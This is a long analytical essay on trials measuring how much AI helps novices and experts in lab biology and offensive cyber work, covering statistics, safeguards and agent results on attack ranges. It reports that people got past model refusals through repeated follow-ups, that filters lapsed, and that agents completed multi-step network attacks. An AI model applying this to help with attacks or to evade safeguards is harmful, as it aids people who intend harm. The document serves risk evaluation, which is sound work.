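Laboratory work that stops one step short may produce nothing usable, whereas an incomplete written protocol can earn partial credit. When several steps must all succeed, few novices finish, and those who do are the trial's top performers. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, nine of the 153 novices finished the core tasks, four with AI and five without.

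### What the novices had to do

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, and 81% were undergraduates. Participants in the AI arm could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that developers use to block dangerous requests. Staff gave no technical instruction to anyone in the trial.

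The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. A pipetting exercise came first, and measuring RNA was an extra task. Hong and colleagues registered completion of all three core tasks in advance as their main outcome. Couriers who took no part in grading mixed the samples from both arms, so the graders didn't know who had used AI. Instruments produced most of the results, which left less room for opinion than grading a written plan would.

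After the last session, but before learning who was in which arm, the researchers lowered one pass mark, the amount of virus required, to a fifth of the original figure. They did this because they had supplied too little material for participants to reach the original amount. The change could not have deliberately favoured either arm, but the number of finishers depends on it.

Finishing the tasks was also easier than making a virus from scratch. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some steps and kept the tasks largely separate, so participants who assembled DNA badly could still succeed at virus production.

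### Why finishing picks out the upper tail

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | With AI (77 people) | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Growing cells (core) | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing virus (core) | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
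| Measuring RNA | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| **All three core tasks** | 5 (7%) | 4 (5%) | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

More than half of the participants grew cells successfully. Far fewer assembled the DNA or produced virus, and finishing required both.

Nine of the 128 people who met the attendance requirement completed both of those tasks. If success at one were unrelated to success at the other, about four would have done so, and an overlap of nine or more would occur only about 1% of the time. So the finishers probably weren't just lucky. They may have been more able, more careful or more persistent than the others.

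Among the 127 participants who took a non-verbal reasoning test at the end, those who scored one standard deviation higher had about 1.9 times the odds of succeeding with the cells, which suggests that ability also mattered. Heavier use of the AI did not reliably predict success at that task, although the interval is wide (0.71 to 2.73 times the odds per standard deviation).

### The comparison of finishers

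The completion rates were 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better, and the one-sided p-value is 0.76. The interval for the ratio is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, because only nine people finished. If one more person had finished with AI and one fewer without it, the ratio would have been 1.23 instead of 0.79. Active Site's own summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, also notes that one or two lucky participants can swing the result.

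Even if AI had doubled every novice's chance of finishing, there would still be about a one in seven chance that four or fewer of nine finishers came from the AI arm.

Hong and colleagues had expected many more finishers. Their pilot simulations suggested that 18.8% of participants would finish without AI and 40.4% with it, a gap that about 75 people per arm would be enough to detect. Experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting) predicted 12% and 27%. At the control arm's actual completion rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. For an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%, it would have needed about 250 people per arm, more than three times as many as it had.

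### Gains on the way to the finish

The AI arm did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval in the table includes a ratio of 1 (no effect). The strongest result was for growing cells (p = 0.059). Among people who met the attendance requirement, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without it (p = 0.025). The AI arm also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing four tasks separately because they considered each a distinct skill. A Bonferroni correction would have lowered the significance threshold to 0.0125, and neither p-value would have met it.

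The researchers also split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these, more people reached the step in the AI arm than in the other arm, and the exception was the final step of the DNA task. This is weaker evidence than 22 separate results would be, because the same people account for every comparison and anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones. On the four preregistered halfway milestones, the AI arm led on three and tied on virus production, where ten people in each arm reached the milestone. None of the differences was significant.

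Hong and colleagues fitted one statistical model to all five tasks. It gives each participant a skill level and each task a difficulty, and it assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so evidence from one task informs the estimate for another. According to the model, AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, which means the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model is right. The model gives a probability of about 86% that AI helps at all.

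For the full core sequence, the model estimates a ratio of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35, but the observed ratio was 0.79. The ratios differ because the model uses 279 successes across the five tasks, while the direct comparison uses nine finishers. The model's estimate depends on the assumption that AI's effects are related across tasks. If AI helped people grow cells but not assemble DNA, the cell results would make the estimate for the full sequence too high. The AI arm fell behind on the DNA task, which only 26 people passed.

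The researchers can report no significant difference in how many people finished and still suggest a modest gain, because novices may get further with AI without finishing. They had planned the comparison of finishers, the separate task comparisons, the milestones and the timing analysis. They had not planned the pooled model, but added it because so few people completed the tasks. They tried four versions, chose one by how well it predicted results left out of the fitting, and found that the others gave broadly similar pooled estimates. That makes it unlikely that they picked a flattering model, but another trial still needs to confirm the gain.

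Active Site's summary blurs this distinction. Right after the completion rates, it gives a best estimate of uplift between 0.69 and 2.4, which is the unplanned model's interval. The planned comparison has the much wider range of 0.24 to 2.62. (The upper limit of 2.62 for a typical task is a coincidence and describes a different quantity.)

Fourteen people in the AI arm produced virus, compared with nine in the control arm, but one fewer person in the AI arm finished. Four of the 14 had also assembled the DNA, compared with five of the nine. AI may have helped more middling participants through one hard task without adding anyone to the top group. The evidence is weak, because chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five.

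### Two smaller trials

In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people, some with a version of Claude and the others with only the internet. It saw no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well. The protocols were fairly basic, so the lack of measured uplift was probably a ceiling effect.

Anthropic took the control group's success as a sign that tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people find hard to put into words, may be less of a barrier than many believe. The larger trial supports this only for some skills. Novices grew cells more easily than Hong and colleagues had expected, but DNA assembly and virus production were much harder for them. (Anthropic helped to pay for that trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The forum and another funder each had a representative on its advisory board, but no authority over the design.)

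*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a protein. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. The number who finished depends on how finishing is defined.

| Definition of finishing | Internet only (5 people) | With AI (5 people) |
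|---|---|---|
| Completed every day's work on the first attempt | 1 | 3 |
| Completed it within two attempts | 3 | 4 |
| Made a protein that the laboratory confirmed | 2 | 3 |

The largest gap between the arms came on the first attempt. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about one time in four. Specialists helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised the number of finishers in both arms after the first attempt.

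The Los Alamos team concluded that almost nobody should be able to complete a good test task without AI. Hong and colleagues' core sequence came close to meeting this standard, since 93% of the control arm failed, but 95% of the AI arm also failed, which produced the floor effect. The Los Alamos team recommends dividing the work into independent segments, so that someone who fails one part still attempts the next.

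The team also offers a rule for the size of the AI group. If a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, the group should have about 100 people, to catch successes that occur about 1% of the time. But at that success rate, there is a 37% chance that nobody in a group of 100 succeeds, and a group would need about 300 people for a 95% chance of at least one success. The control group would need to be at least as large before anyone could credit AI with the success.

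### What novice finishers can tell us about trained workers

Five people finished without AI, which shows that some novices can learn these skills from the internet in eight weeks, at least in a well-equipped laboratory. This helps in judging the threat from untrained people, but it is little evidence of how much AI would help a trained laboratory worker.

Trained workers would presumably pass most of these tasks without help. Someone with an independent 90% chance of succeeding at each of the three core tasks would finish all three 73% of the time, so AI could multiply their chance of finishing by at most 1.37. The novices' interval extends to 2.62, so it doesn't rule out any benefit such a person could get. Measuring how much AI helps trained workers would require harder tasks or a different measure, such as time or the number of failed attempts.

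Hong and colleagues used the cell task to check whether AI helped more experienced participants more or less. Each additional standard deviation of biology experience was associated with an AI benefit about a third smaller, measured in odds. The interval runs from two-thirds smaller to a third larger, so even the direction is uncertain. Experience also varied little, with 84% of participants scoring 10 or less on a 30-point scale. Applying the trend to professionals would be a guess, because no one in the trial was like them.

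The researchers' explanation for the weak results assumes that experts catch a chatbot's mistakes and novices often don't, which suggests the opposite trend. Participants' ratings fit this explanation. The AI users' belief that the models had helped them fell between the second and eighth weeks, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

As of November 2026, no published laboratory trial appears to compare trained biologists with and without AI. OpenAI has reported a related demonstration in which GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard laboratory procedure and scientists carried them out. After several rounds, the procedure was more than 79 times as efficient as the original. This is evidence that a model can improve laboratory work, but it doesn't measure uplift, because the scientists only followed the model's instructions and no comparison group tried to improve the procedure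 without it.

Luca Righetti, a co-author of the novice trial, wrote a post for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, on why trials of experts lag behind. He says expert teams are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when the work is new, and dual-use research needs closer oversight. He wants researchers to start piloting expert trials now. The novice trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and he considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

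### Results from models of mid-2025

Participants began the trial with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in its last weeks. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

A later reanalysis suggests that newer models might have helped more. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND read the AI arm's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the DNA task. Before assembling anything by hand, participants had to choose the right materials, which they could do entirely on a computer.

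| Stage of the DNA task | People in the AI arm |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Passed the task | 12 |

The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, including those who also requested wrong ones. Only 21% of them went on to pass, which made poor laboratory skills look like the main obstacle, but the figure is 41% on the new count. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

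The 41% is probably too high for the participants who chose wrongly, since those who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory, but it can serve as an upper estimate. If better advice had led all 60 people to choose the right materials and method, and 41% of them had passed, the number who passed the DNA task would have roughly doubled, from 12 to about 25. If the number of finishers had doubled too, eight people with AI would have finished, compared with five without it. That difference would still be far from statistically significant, so a trial of the same size could miss a substantial improvement in the models.

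A trained worker might not have needed the advice, or might have noticed it was wrong. If so, better models would narrow the gap between novices and trained workers on this task mainly by helping the novices. The effect could be quite different on harder work, where trained people also need advice.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* compares the laboratory result with the roughly fourfold gain that Zhang and colleagues reported on written benchmarks, and infers that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The reanalysis complicates that inference, because many people in the laboratory trial failed at a digital step. The two studies also used different participants, tasks and measures of uplift.

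Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would show whether better advice produces more finishers. Righetti proposes running such trials about every six months, since four frontier models came out during this one. He suggests that an uplift of 15 percentage points would be meaningful, and a trial of the same size would detect it more than four times in five. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

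## Experts and novices in cyber trials

In two recent cyber trials, AI seemed to help novices more than it helped skilled participants. Neither trial shows that expert attackers would gain little, because one did not set out to recruit experts and the other tested models from 2024. With almost no human help, AI agents have since solved the challenges that most participants in the first of these trials failed to solve.

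### RAND's trial for the AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, commissioned RAND to study how AI affects attackers less skilled than expert security researchers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 157 people that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Half had AI tools, which were chatbots based on leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

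Participants had eight hours to work on challenges involving networks, operating systems and software weaknesses. RAND built three attack chains, each a sequence of linked steps that a participant had to complete in full. The chains were capture-the-flag challenges, in which people prove success by retrieving a hidden string of text. Scoring this way avoids the disagreements between graders that complicate planning trials.

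On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants, some of whom had a cybersecurity background. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. Most estimated gains in completing a whole chain were not statistically significant in either group, and Aguirre and colleagues described the evidence that novices gained more as limited.

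Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that AI gave people some basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than improving their work at every step. Experienced attackers already have these skills, so they probably wouldn't get this part of the gain. It is more relevant to how many people could become attackers.

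The models also refused at least one request from half of the AI arm, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured uplift from models with their safeguards on, and a helpful-only model might have given more.

### Testing 18 points against 5

AI's uplift differed by 13 points between the two tiers. The subgroup test applied earlier to OpenAI's cohorts can check whether chance might explain this gap, given the number of people in each cell and their completion rates. If RAND's tiers were equal in size and everyone attempted the easiest chain, each of the four cells had about 39 people. Suppose also that AI raised completion from 20% to 38% among novices and from 50% to 55% among technical participants.

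The standard error of a completion rate *p* among *n* people is √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). The standard errors of the two gains are then:

- Novices: √(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 39 + 0.38 × 0.62 ÷ 39) = 0.10
- Technical participants: √(0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 39 + 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 39) = 0.11

Novices gained 13 points more than technical participants, with a standard error of √(0.10² + 0.11²), or 15 points. If the two groups' true gains were equal, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 40% of the time. The 95% interval runs from novices gaining 17 points less than technical participants to novices gaining 43 points more.

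The result depends somewhat on the assumed completion rates, but even in the most precise case, where nobody in either tier finished without AI, the p-value would be about 0.07. The evidence would be weaker if some people never attempted the easiest chain or if there were more than two tiers, because the cells would be smaller. With the rates assumed above, a trial would need about 1,650 people, more than ten times as many as RAND had, for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 13 points.

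So the trial doesn't show whether novices gain more than technical participants or the same amount, even on the chain where the difference was most visible.

The technical participants could even show a larger gain than the novices if the gain is measured, as with the biologists' protocols, by the share of the remaining gap to 100% that AI closed. If AI took novices from 10% to 28% and technical participants from 85% to 90%, it would have closed 20% of the gap for novices and 33% for technical participants.

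### Who gains most depends on the length of the chain

Even if novices really do gain more from AI on an easy chain of steps, experts might gain more on a hard one. Suppose AI halves everyone's chance of failing at each step and the steps are independent. The table shows the chance of completing an invented chain for three people of different skill.

| Chance of passing each step, without → with AI | Chain of 3 steps | Chain of 10 steps |
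|---|---|---|
| Weak: 50% → 75% | 13% → 42% (+30 points) | 0.1% → 6% (+6 points) |
| Middling: 80% → 90% | 51% → 73% (+22 points) | 11% → 35% (+24 points) |
| Strong: 95% → 97.5% | 86% → 93% (+7 points) | 60% → 78% (+18 points) |

On the short chain, the weak performer gains the most and the strong performer the least, which resembles RAND's result on its easiest chain. On the long chain, the weak performer gains the least. AI gives all three people the same help at every step on both chains, so only the chain's length explains the reversal.

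RAND's harder chains might have shown a similar pattern if the trial had included people who could sometimes finish them. Nearly all the participants failed, and this floor effect hid any differences between the tiers.

### Times among the people who finished

Among people who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Neither difference was significant. Aguirre and colleagues cautiously suggest that novices may gain more speed, but the comparison includes only people who finished. AI may change who finishes, which can undo the balance that random assignment creates.

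In an invented example, Ann and Ben attempt the same challenge. Without AI, Ann finishes in four hours and Ben fails. With AI, Ann finishes in two hours and Ben in eight. AI halves Ann's time and lets Ben finish, but it appears to slow people down because the average time among finishers, which now includes Ben, rises from four hours to five.

The bias can also overstate how much AI speeds people up. If Ben had finished in one hour with AI while Ann still took four, the average would have fallen to 2.5 hours. Finishers would look 1.6 times as fast with AI, although Ann, the only one who could finish without it, would have been no faster.

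The ratio of 2.2 therefore doesn't measure how much AI sped up novices who could already do the work. Some novices in the AI arm probably finished only because they had AI, and they may have been slower or faster than the rest. The eight-hour limit also makes the speedup harder to estimate, because it excludes anyone who would have finished in nine.

Statisticians can put limits on the bias if they assume that AI never causes a capable person to fail. They estimate what share of the finishers with AI finished only because of it, then drop that share from the slowest finishers, and then instead from the fastest. In the original example, one of the two finishers with AI needed it to finish. Dropping the slower one leaves Ann's two hours, so AI would have doubled the speed, while dropping the faster one leaves Ben's eight hours, so AI would have halved it. Analysts can't narrow this range without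 knowing which of the two needed AI to finish.

The range is wider when AI adds many finishers. Under the completion rates assumed earlier, 18 of every 38 novices who finished with AI (47%) would not have finished without it, compared with 5 of every 55 technical participants (9%). The larger ratio is therefore less reliable.

A better summary is the share of all participants who have finished by each hour, which also counts the people who fail. By this measure, the AI arm is never behind in Ann and Ben's case. After two hours, one of them has finished with AI and neither has without it. After four hours, one has finished in each arm. After eight hours, both have finished with AI, but only Ann has without it.

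This matters particularly for skilled attackers because, like Ann, they would often succeed without AI, and it may mostly make them faster. The time ratios from RAND's trial can't separate people like Ann from people like Ben, so they don't show whether speed is the main benefit for skilled attackers.

### Trials with people who knew the field

Meta compared experts with novices for *CyberSecEval 3* (2024), a set of tests of its models' cyber risks. It recruited 62 of its own staff, 31 with experience in offensive security and 31 without. Each person attempted one hacking challenge using only the internet, then a different one of similar difficulty using both the internet and Llama 3 405B. Neither group did significantly better with the model.

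Everyone in Meta's study used the model on their second challenge, so practice from the first could have made the model look more useful, and tiredness could have made it look less useful. The study tested one model that is now more than two years old, so its results are mainly of historical interest.

A later study, *Decompiling the Synergy*, fixed the problem with the order. Basque, Doria and colleagues presented it at a security conference in February 2026. It examined reverse engineering, the work of figuring out what a program does without its source code, which both attackers and defenders need to do. The participants were 24 self-described experts, with an average of six years' experience, and 24 self-described novices, with an average of two.

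Each participant analysed two programs and had AI help on only one, chosen at random. The researchers had designed the programs to be equally hard and found no significant difference in how well people understood them. Participants could choose among several models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two graders scored each written explanation from 0 to 8. The main measure was the understanding rate, the score divided by the minutes spent.

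Novices averaged 0.04 points per minute without AI and 0.07 with it, a gain of about 98% based on the unrounded rates (p = 0.03). Their rate with AI did not differ significantly from the experts' rate. Experts made only marginal gains from AI.

Elsewhere in the paper, Basque and colleagues give the novices' rate without AI as 0.06, which would make the gain much smaller. That figure is probably an average over both programs, including the one each novice analysed with AI, because the novices' score in the same passage, 3.12, matches the average of all their work. If so, the 98% gain stands, but the check that experts outperformed novices without AI seems to have included some work done with AI.

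The finding that novices reached expert level needs two qualifications. First, it is based on understanding rate, so a novice could match an expert's rate without matching the expert's result. A person who scores 3 in 30 minutes has the same rate as one who scores 8 in 80 minutes, but only the second has fully understood the program. Second, the rubric suited the models' strengths, because 5 of its 14 checkpoints gave credit for naming standard algorithms, which the models recognised more accurately than people did.

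The study is also too small to confirm that experts gained less than novices, though they may well have. The novices gained about 0.035 points per minute, and the p-value of 0.03 implies a standard error of roughly 0.016. If the experts' rates varied about as much, their data would be compatible with a gain of about 0.03, nearly as large as the novices'. A gap this large between the two groups' gains would then arise by chance about one time in six.

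In their tests, Basque and colleagues also treated the work with and without AI as if different people had done it. Each person did both, so the researchers could have checked whether individual gains shrank as skill rose. That would have shown more about the best reverse engineers than two group averages.

### Why experts gained little from the 2024 models

The experts did save time on some tasks. Participants identified standard algorithms up to 2.4 times as fast with AI. They often spent the saved time on the unusual parts of the program, according to a summary by EURECOM, a French engineering school whose researchers took part in the study. An overall average can hide this kind of change.

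In about 20% of sessions, participants followed false leads suggested by a model, such as a weakness that did not exist, and spent up to twice as long as they otherwise would have. According to EURECOM, experts frequently followed these leads too. Using the models to look for weaknesses was the only use associated with lower understanding.

This result is some evidence against the idea that experts gain from AI because they catch its errors. Anthropic saw signs of this among its plant disease specialists, but expertise did little to protect the reverse engineers from AI errors. One difference is that a false lead in reverse engineering can take even a suspicious expert a long time to disprove. EURECOM compares the result with a METR trial in which experienced software developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools from early 2025, largely because they had to check and correct the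 output.

The top performers in the reverse-engineering study tended to ask the model for a summary when they first opened a piece of code, then do the detailed work by hand. People who worked this way had an understanding rate about 63% higher than people who used the model late or repeatedly. Participants chose their own habits, so abler people may simply work this way. The difference at least suggests that an average over all experts includes both people who used the tool well and people who used it badly.

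In an in-person hacking competition run for *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), participants with more expertise gave the AI more technical detail and got better results, while novices wrote poor prompts that led to errors and failed tasks. In a trial OpenAI reported in 2024, biologists also asked GPT-4 more detailed questions than students did.

### Elite teams in a public competition

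Competitions attract far more skilled people than trials do, but participants choose whether to use AI. Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training, analysed a three-day contest with 36 challenges, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. The AI teams' advantage in solving challenges was largest, at 3.89 times, on medium-difficulty challenges, and narrowed to 1.69 times among the top 5% of teams. The best human-only team solved all 36, and the best AI team solved 32.

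That last comparison is the reverse of RAND's 2024 planning exercise, where most teams had AI and one of them came first. Here 89% of the teams worked without AI, so if AI made no difference, a human-only team would come first about 89% of the time. The perfect score shows that at least one team could do everything in the contest without AI, but it is almost no evidence of whether AI would have helped or hindered that team.

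Comparing the top 5% of each group is fairer because it doesn't favour the larger one, though 5% of 120 is only six teams. The bigger problem is that teams that bring AI agents to a hacking contest may differ from other teams in many ways, for example by being more experienced or more willing to spend money.

The company also reported that elite teams with AI completed challenges three to four times as fast. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) accordingly presented the contest as good news for experienced teams and bad news for beginners, the opposite of the pattern in RAND's trial. The contest can support both readings, because elite teams had the smaller advantage in challenges solved but a large one in speed. The speed figure may also have Ann and Ben's problem, because only completed challenges have completion times.

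### Agents that needed almost no help

RAND repeated its challenges with AI agents and published the results on 25 June 2026, four weeks after the human trial. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, used Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model run commands on a computer instead of only giving advice. With the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and people stepped in only to deal with stalled processes.

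The human participants had eight hours and a chatbot, and almost none of them completed the harder challenges. RAND's comparison with AI agents does not establish that the people limited the results, because it changed two things at once. The agents ran on newer models than the participants had used, and they could act on the system directly, whereas a person with a chatbot has to read the advice, carry it out and report back. RAND did not describe running the 2025 models alone on the same challenges, which would have separated the two explanations. Zhang and colleagues did make this kind of comparison on biology benchmarks, and the models alone often outscored the novices using them.

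Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that a different model had already made on the same target, so at least one attempt was easier than a fresh start. RAND's researchers claim that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. That is a reasonable inference from their simple prompts, but they ran the agents themselves and did not test the claim with novices.

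The follow-up still changes the meaning of the earlier finding of no significant difference between the arms. A person assisted by AI can fail because the model lacks the necessary knowledge or because the person can't apply it, and RAND's human trial could not distinguish these causes. When an agent does the work itself, the second obstacle mostly disappears, so the finding that chatbots did not significantly help people in late 2025 gives little reassurance about an attacker with an agent in 2026.

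It also changes what RAND would find if it ran this kind of trial again. If everyone in the AI arm could start an agent that nearly always succeeds, the uplift would be about 100 points minus the control arm's completion rate. On the harder chains, where almost nobody succeeded alone, novices and technical participants would both gain nearly 100 points. On the easiest chain, technical participants would gain less than novices only if more of them could complete it without AI. A ceiling effect would replace the floor effect, and the trial could not measure what a skilled person adds to an agent.

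In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues built eight attack tasks within a novice's reach to study how much code written by mid-2025 AI models helps low-skilled attackers. By the time of RAND's follow-up, an agent could both write the code and run it.

### Experts and the newest agents

Professionals might have solved the challenges that RAND's participants could not. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, measured how long its cyber tasks take people, with help from ten professional security experts, and compared these times with the models' success rates. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Opus 4.6 succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert about three hours.

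Opus 4.6 was among the models that solved RAND's challenges. If it could solve each one in under an hour, most would probably take an expert no more than a few hours, although the two sets of tasks may not be comparable. In that case, professionals might have completed RAND's hardest chain without AI, and in a trial that included them, experts would have scored near the maximum and novices near the minimum.

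AISI has since moved to testing longer operations on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice or testing. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that by May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10. No model had completed the industrial range before.

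In December, AISI published results from a cyber range that it had hardened with help from security specialists and that had no deliberately planted route of attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

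AISI gave several caveats about this. It had switched off the models' safeguards, a configuration error had given them a better starting position than AISI intended, and the range had automated protection but no security team to respond. Sperisen and colleagues had already called for tests with active defenders, who can notice an intruder and change the situation, and may have AI of their own.

AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, though it thought a person steering the agent could improve its results. No published trial up to December 2026 appears to have randomly assigned professional hackers to work with or without a current agent. To find out what expertise still contributes, researchers would need to compare experts alone, agents alone, and experts directing agents on the same cyber range. The range would also have to be hard enough that the agents alone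 often fail.

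## From the best participants to expert attackers

Reasoning from a trial's best participants to expert attackers, meaning skilled people or groups that intend harm, takes four premises:

1. The participants resemble attackers in skill, motive and persistence.
2. A higher score means a higher chance of real success.
3. Attackers would have the same model, safeguards and time as the participants.
4. The best person in a small group is close to the best person who exists.

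None of these holds fully in the trials so far. Some of the resulting errors understate how dangerous expert attackers are, and others overstate how dangerous a model is.

### Skill, motive and persistence

Skill is the easiest of the three to match, because researchers can recruit trained people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test in which the company's science fellows tried to plan an attack with the model's help. The model did a substantial part of the design work, but the plans had large gaps and were only marginally feasible. The fellows also found that they needed their own expertise to ask questions that got useful answers. How much someone gets from the model might therefore depend on their training, and a specialist in the right field might have got more than the fellows did.

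Volunteers stop when the session ends, but an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a biologist has a 2% chance of writing a workable plan in one session. Over 50 sessions, the chance of at least one success would be 64% if the attempts were independent. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because a person who has misunderstood a step will probably get it wrong again. The attacker also has to recognise which of the 50 plans would work.

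When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult questions about creative biology, the model averaged 0.45 out of 1, but scored 0.81 when Anthropic counted only its best answer to each question across 30 attempts. Anthropic considered the average more realistic because it assumed an attacker couldn't tell which answers were right. That is reasonable for novices, but a specialist who could spot some of the right answers would score between the two figures, so the average may understate what an expert could get by asking repeatedly. However, a specialist might also miss many correct answers, since SecureBio, which wrote the questions, expected human experts to score only about 10%.

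Unlike volunteers, real attackers also have to work in secret, obtain materials without attracting attention and do without advice from colleagues. Developers can't easily judge how far these disadvantages offset attackers' persistence. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that governments know things about attackers' plans and intentions that companies don't.

### Whether scores predict success

In June 2025, Ho and Berg of Epoch AI examined the biological risk tests of eight developers in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They found that sets of automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They argued that a low score on such questions is a good sign, but a high score is ambiguous because the questions leave out most of the complications of real work.

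People who doubt that AI adds much biological risk usually point to physical obstacles, such as hands-on laboratory skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory. Ho and Berg agreed that written trials measure neither properly. But they thought the doubters might be overstating both obstacles, since virologists don't seem to rank hands-on skill far above other difficulties, and many people already have access to laboratories.

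This objection is much stronger for novices than for experts, although experts also find it hard to carry out a good protocol. A working virologist already has the hands-on skill and may have the laboratory, so a good written plan removes a larger share of the remaining obstacles.

Ho and Berg expected laboratory trials to leave much of the uncertainty unresolved. Such a trial overstates uplift if its task is too simple or if the researchers supply equipment that an attacker would struggle to get. It understates uplift if it ends too soon or if its participants are less determined than an attacker would be. In Active Site's trial, which began later that month, the researchers supplied the laboratory and simplified some steps, which could overstate uplift, but participants had only eight weeks, which could understate it.

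Ho and Berg nevertheless thought that Anthropic was largely justified in adding stricter safeguards to Opus 4. They didn't consider the tests strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but thought the tests made this too plausible to rule out.

That September, Anthropic addressed several of the same doubts, the closest any developer came to a reply. It called written trials "imperfect proxies" that leave out tacit knowledge, access to materials and persistence, but said they still showed that AI could plausibly help a malicious non-expert more than the internet does. In response to the point about laboratory skill, it cited its pilot of eight people and its funding for a larger trial. It added that its own staff disagreed about the size of the risk.

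Anthropic thus conceded the main point about realism, but it didn't answer the complaint about secrecy. It explained neither where its limits on uplift ratios came from nor whether scores could exceed 100%, both of which Ho and Berg had asked. Its defence also concerned non-experts, so it gave no reason to think a high score predicts success for an expert.

### The model, its safeguards and the time available

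A trial with a helpful-only model overstates the help that most people would get, because the public version refuses dangerous requests. But safeguards sometimes fail. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that the filters that block help with biological weapons had not run for eleven months on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors gave feedback on its models.

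Anthropic had another model flag the risky conversations. Staff read the 62 flagged transcripts that didn't come from the company's own teams or deliberate testing, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The episode shows that people outside the company could get unfiltered access, though not that an attacker benefited from it. A helpful-only trial is therefore a fair test of what such a person could have received, even if it is a poor estimate of what the general public would receive.

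Real attackers may also use weaker models than the ones in the newest trials. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It found no misuse of Anthropic's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes, apart from one case of illicit distillation (using a model's outputs to train another model).

But attackers used the weaker models more intensively than most trial participants do. In most of the cyber operations, AI agents carried out or coordinated much of the work, and some operations went on for weeks. PhD biologists in Anthropic's protocol trials had 16 hours. A trial can therefore underestimate what attackers achieve even when its participants have a better model, because they have too little time and automation.

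### How rare the best attacker is

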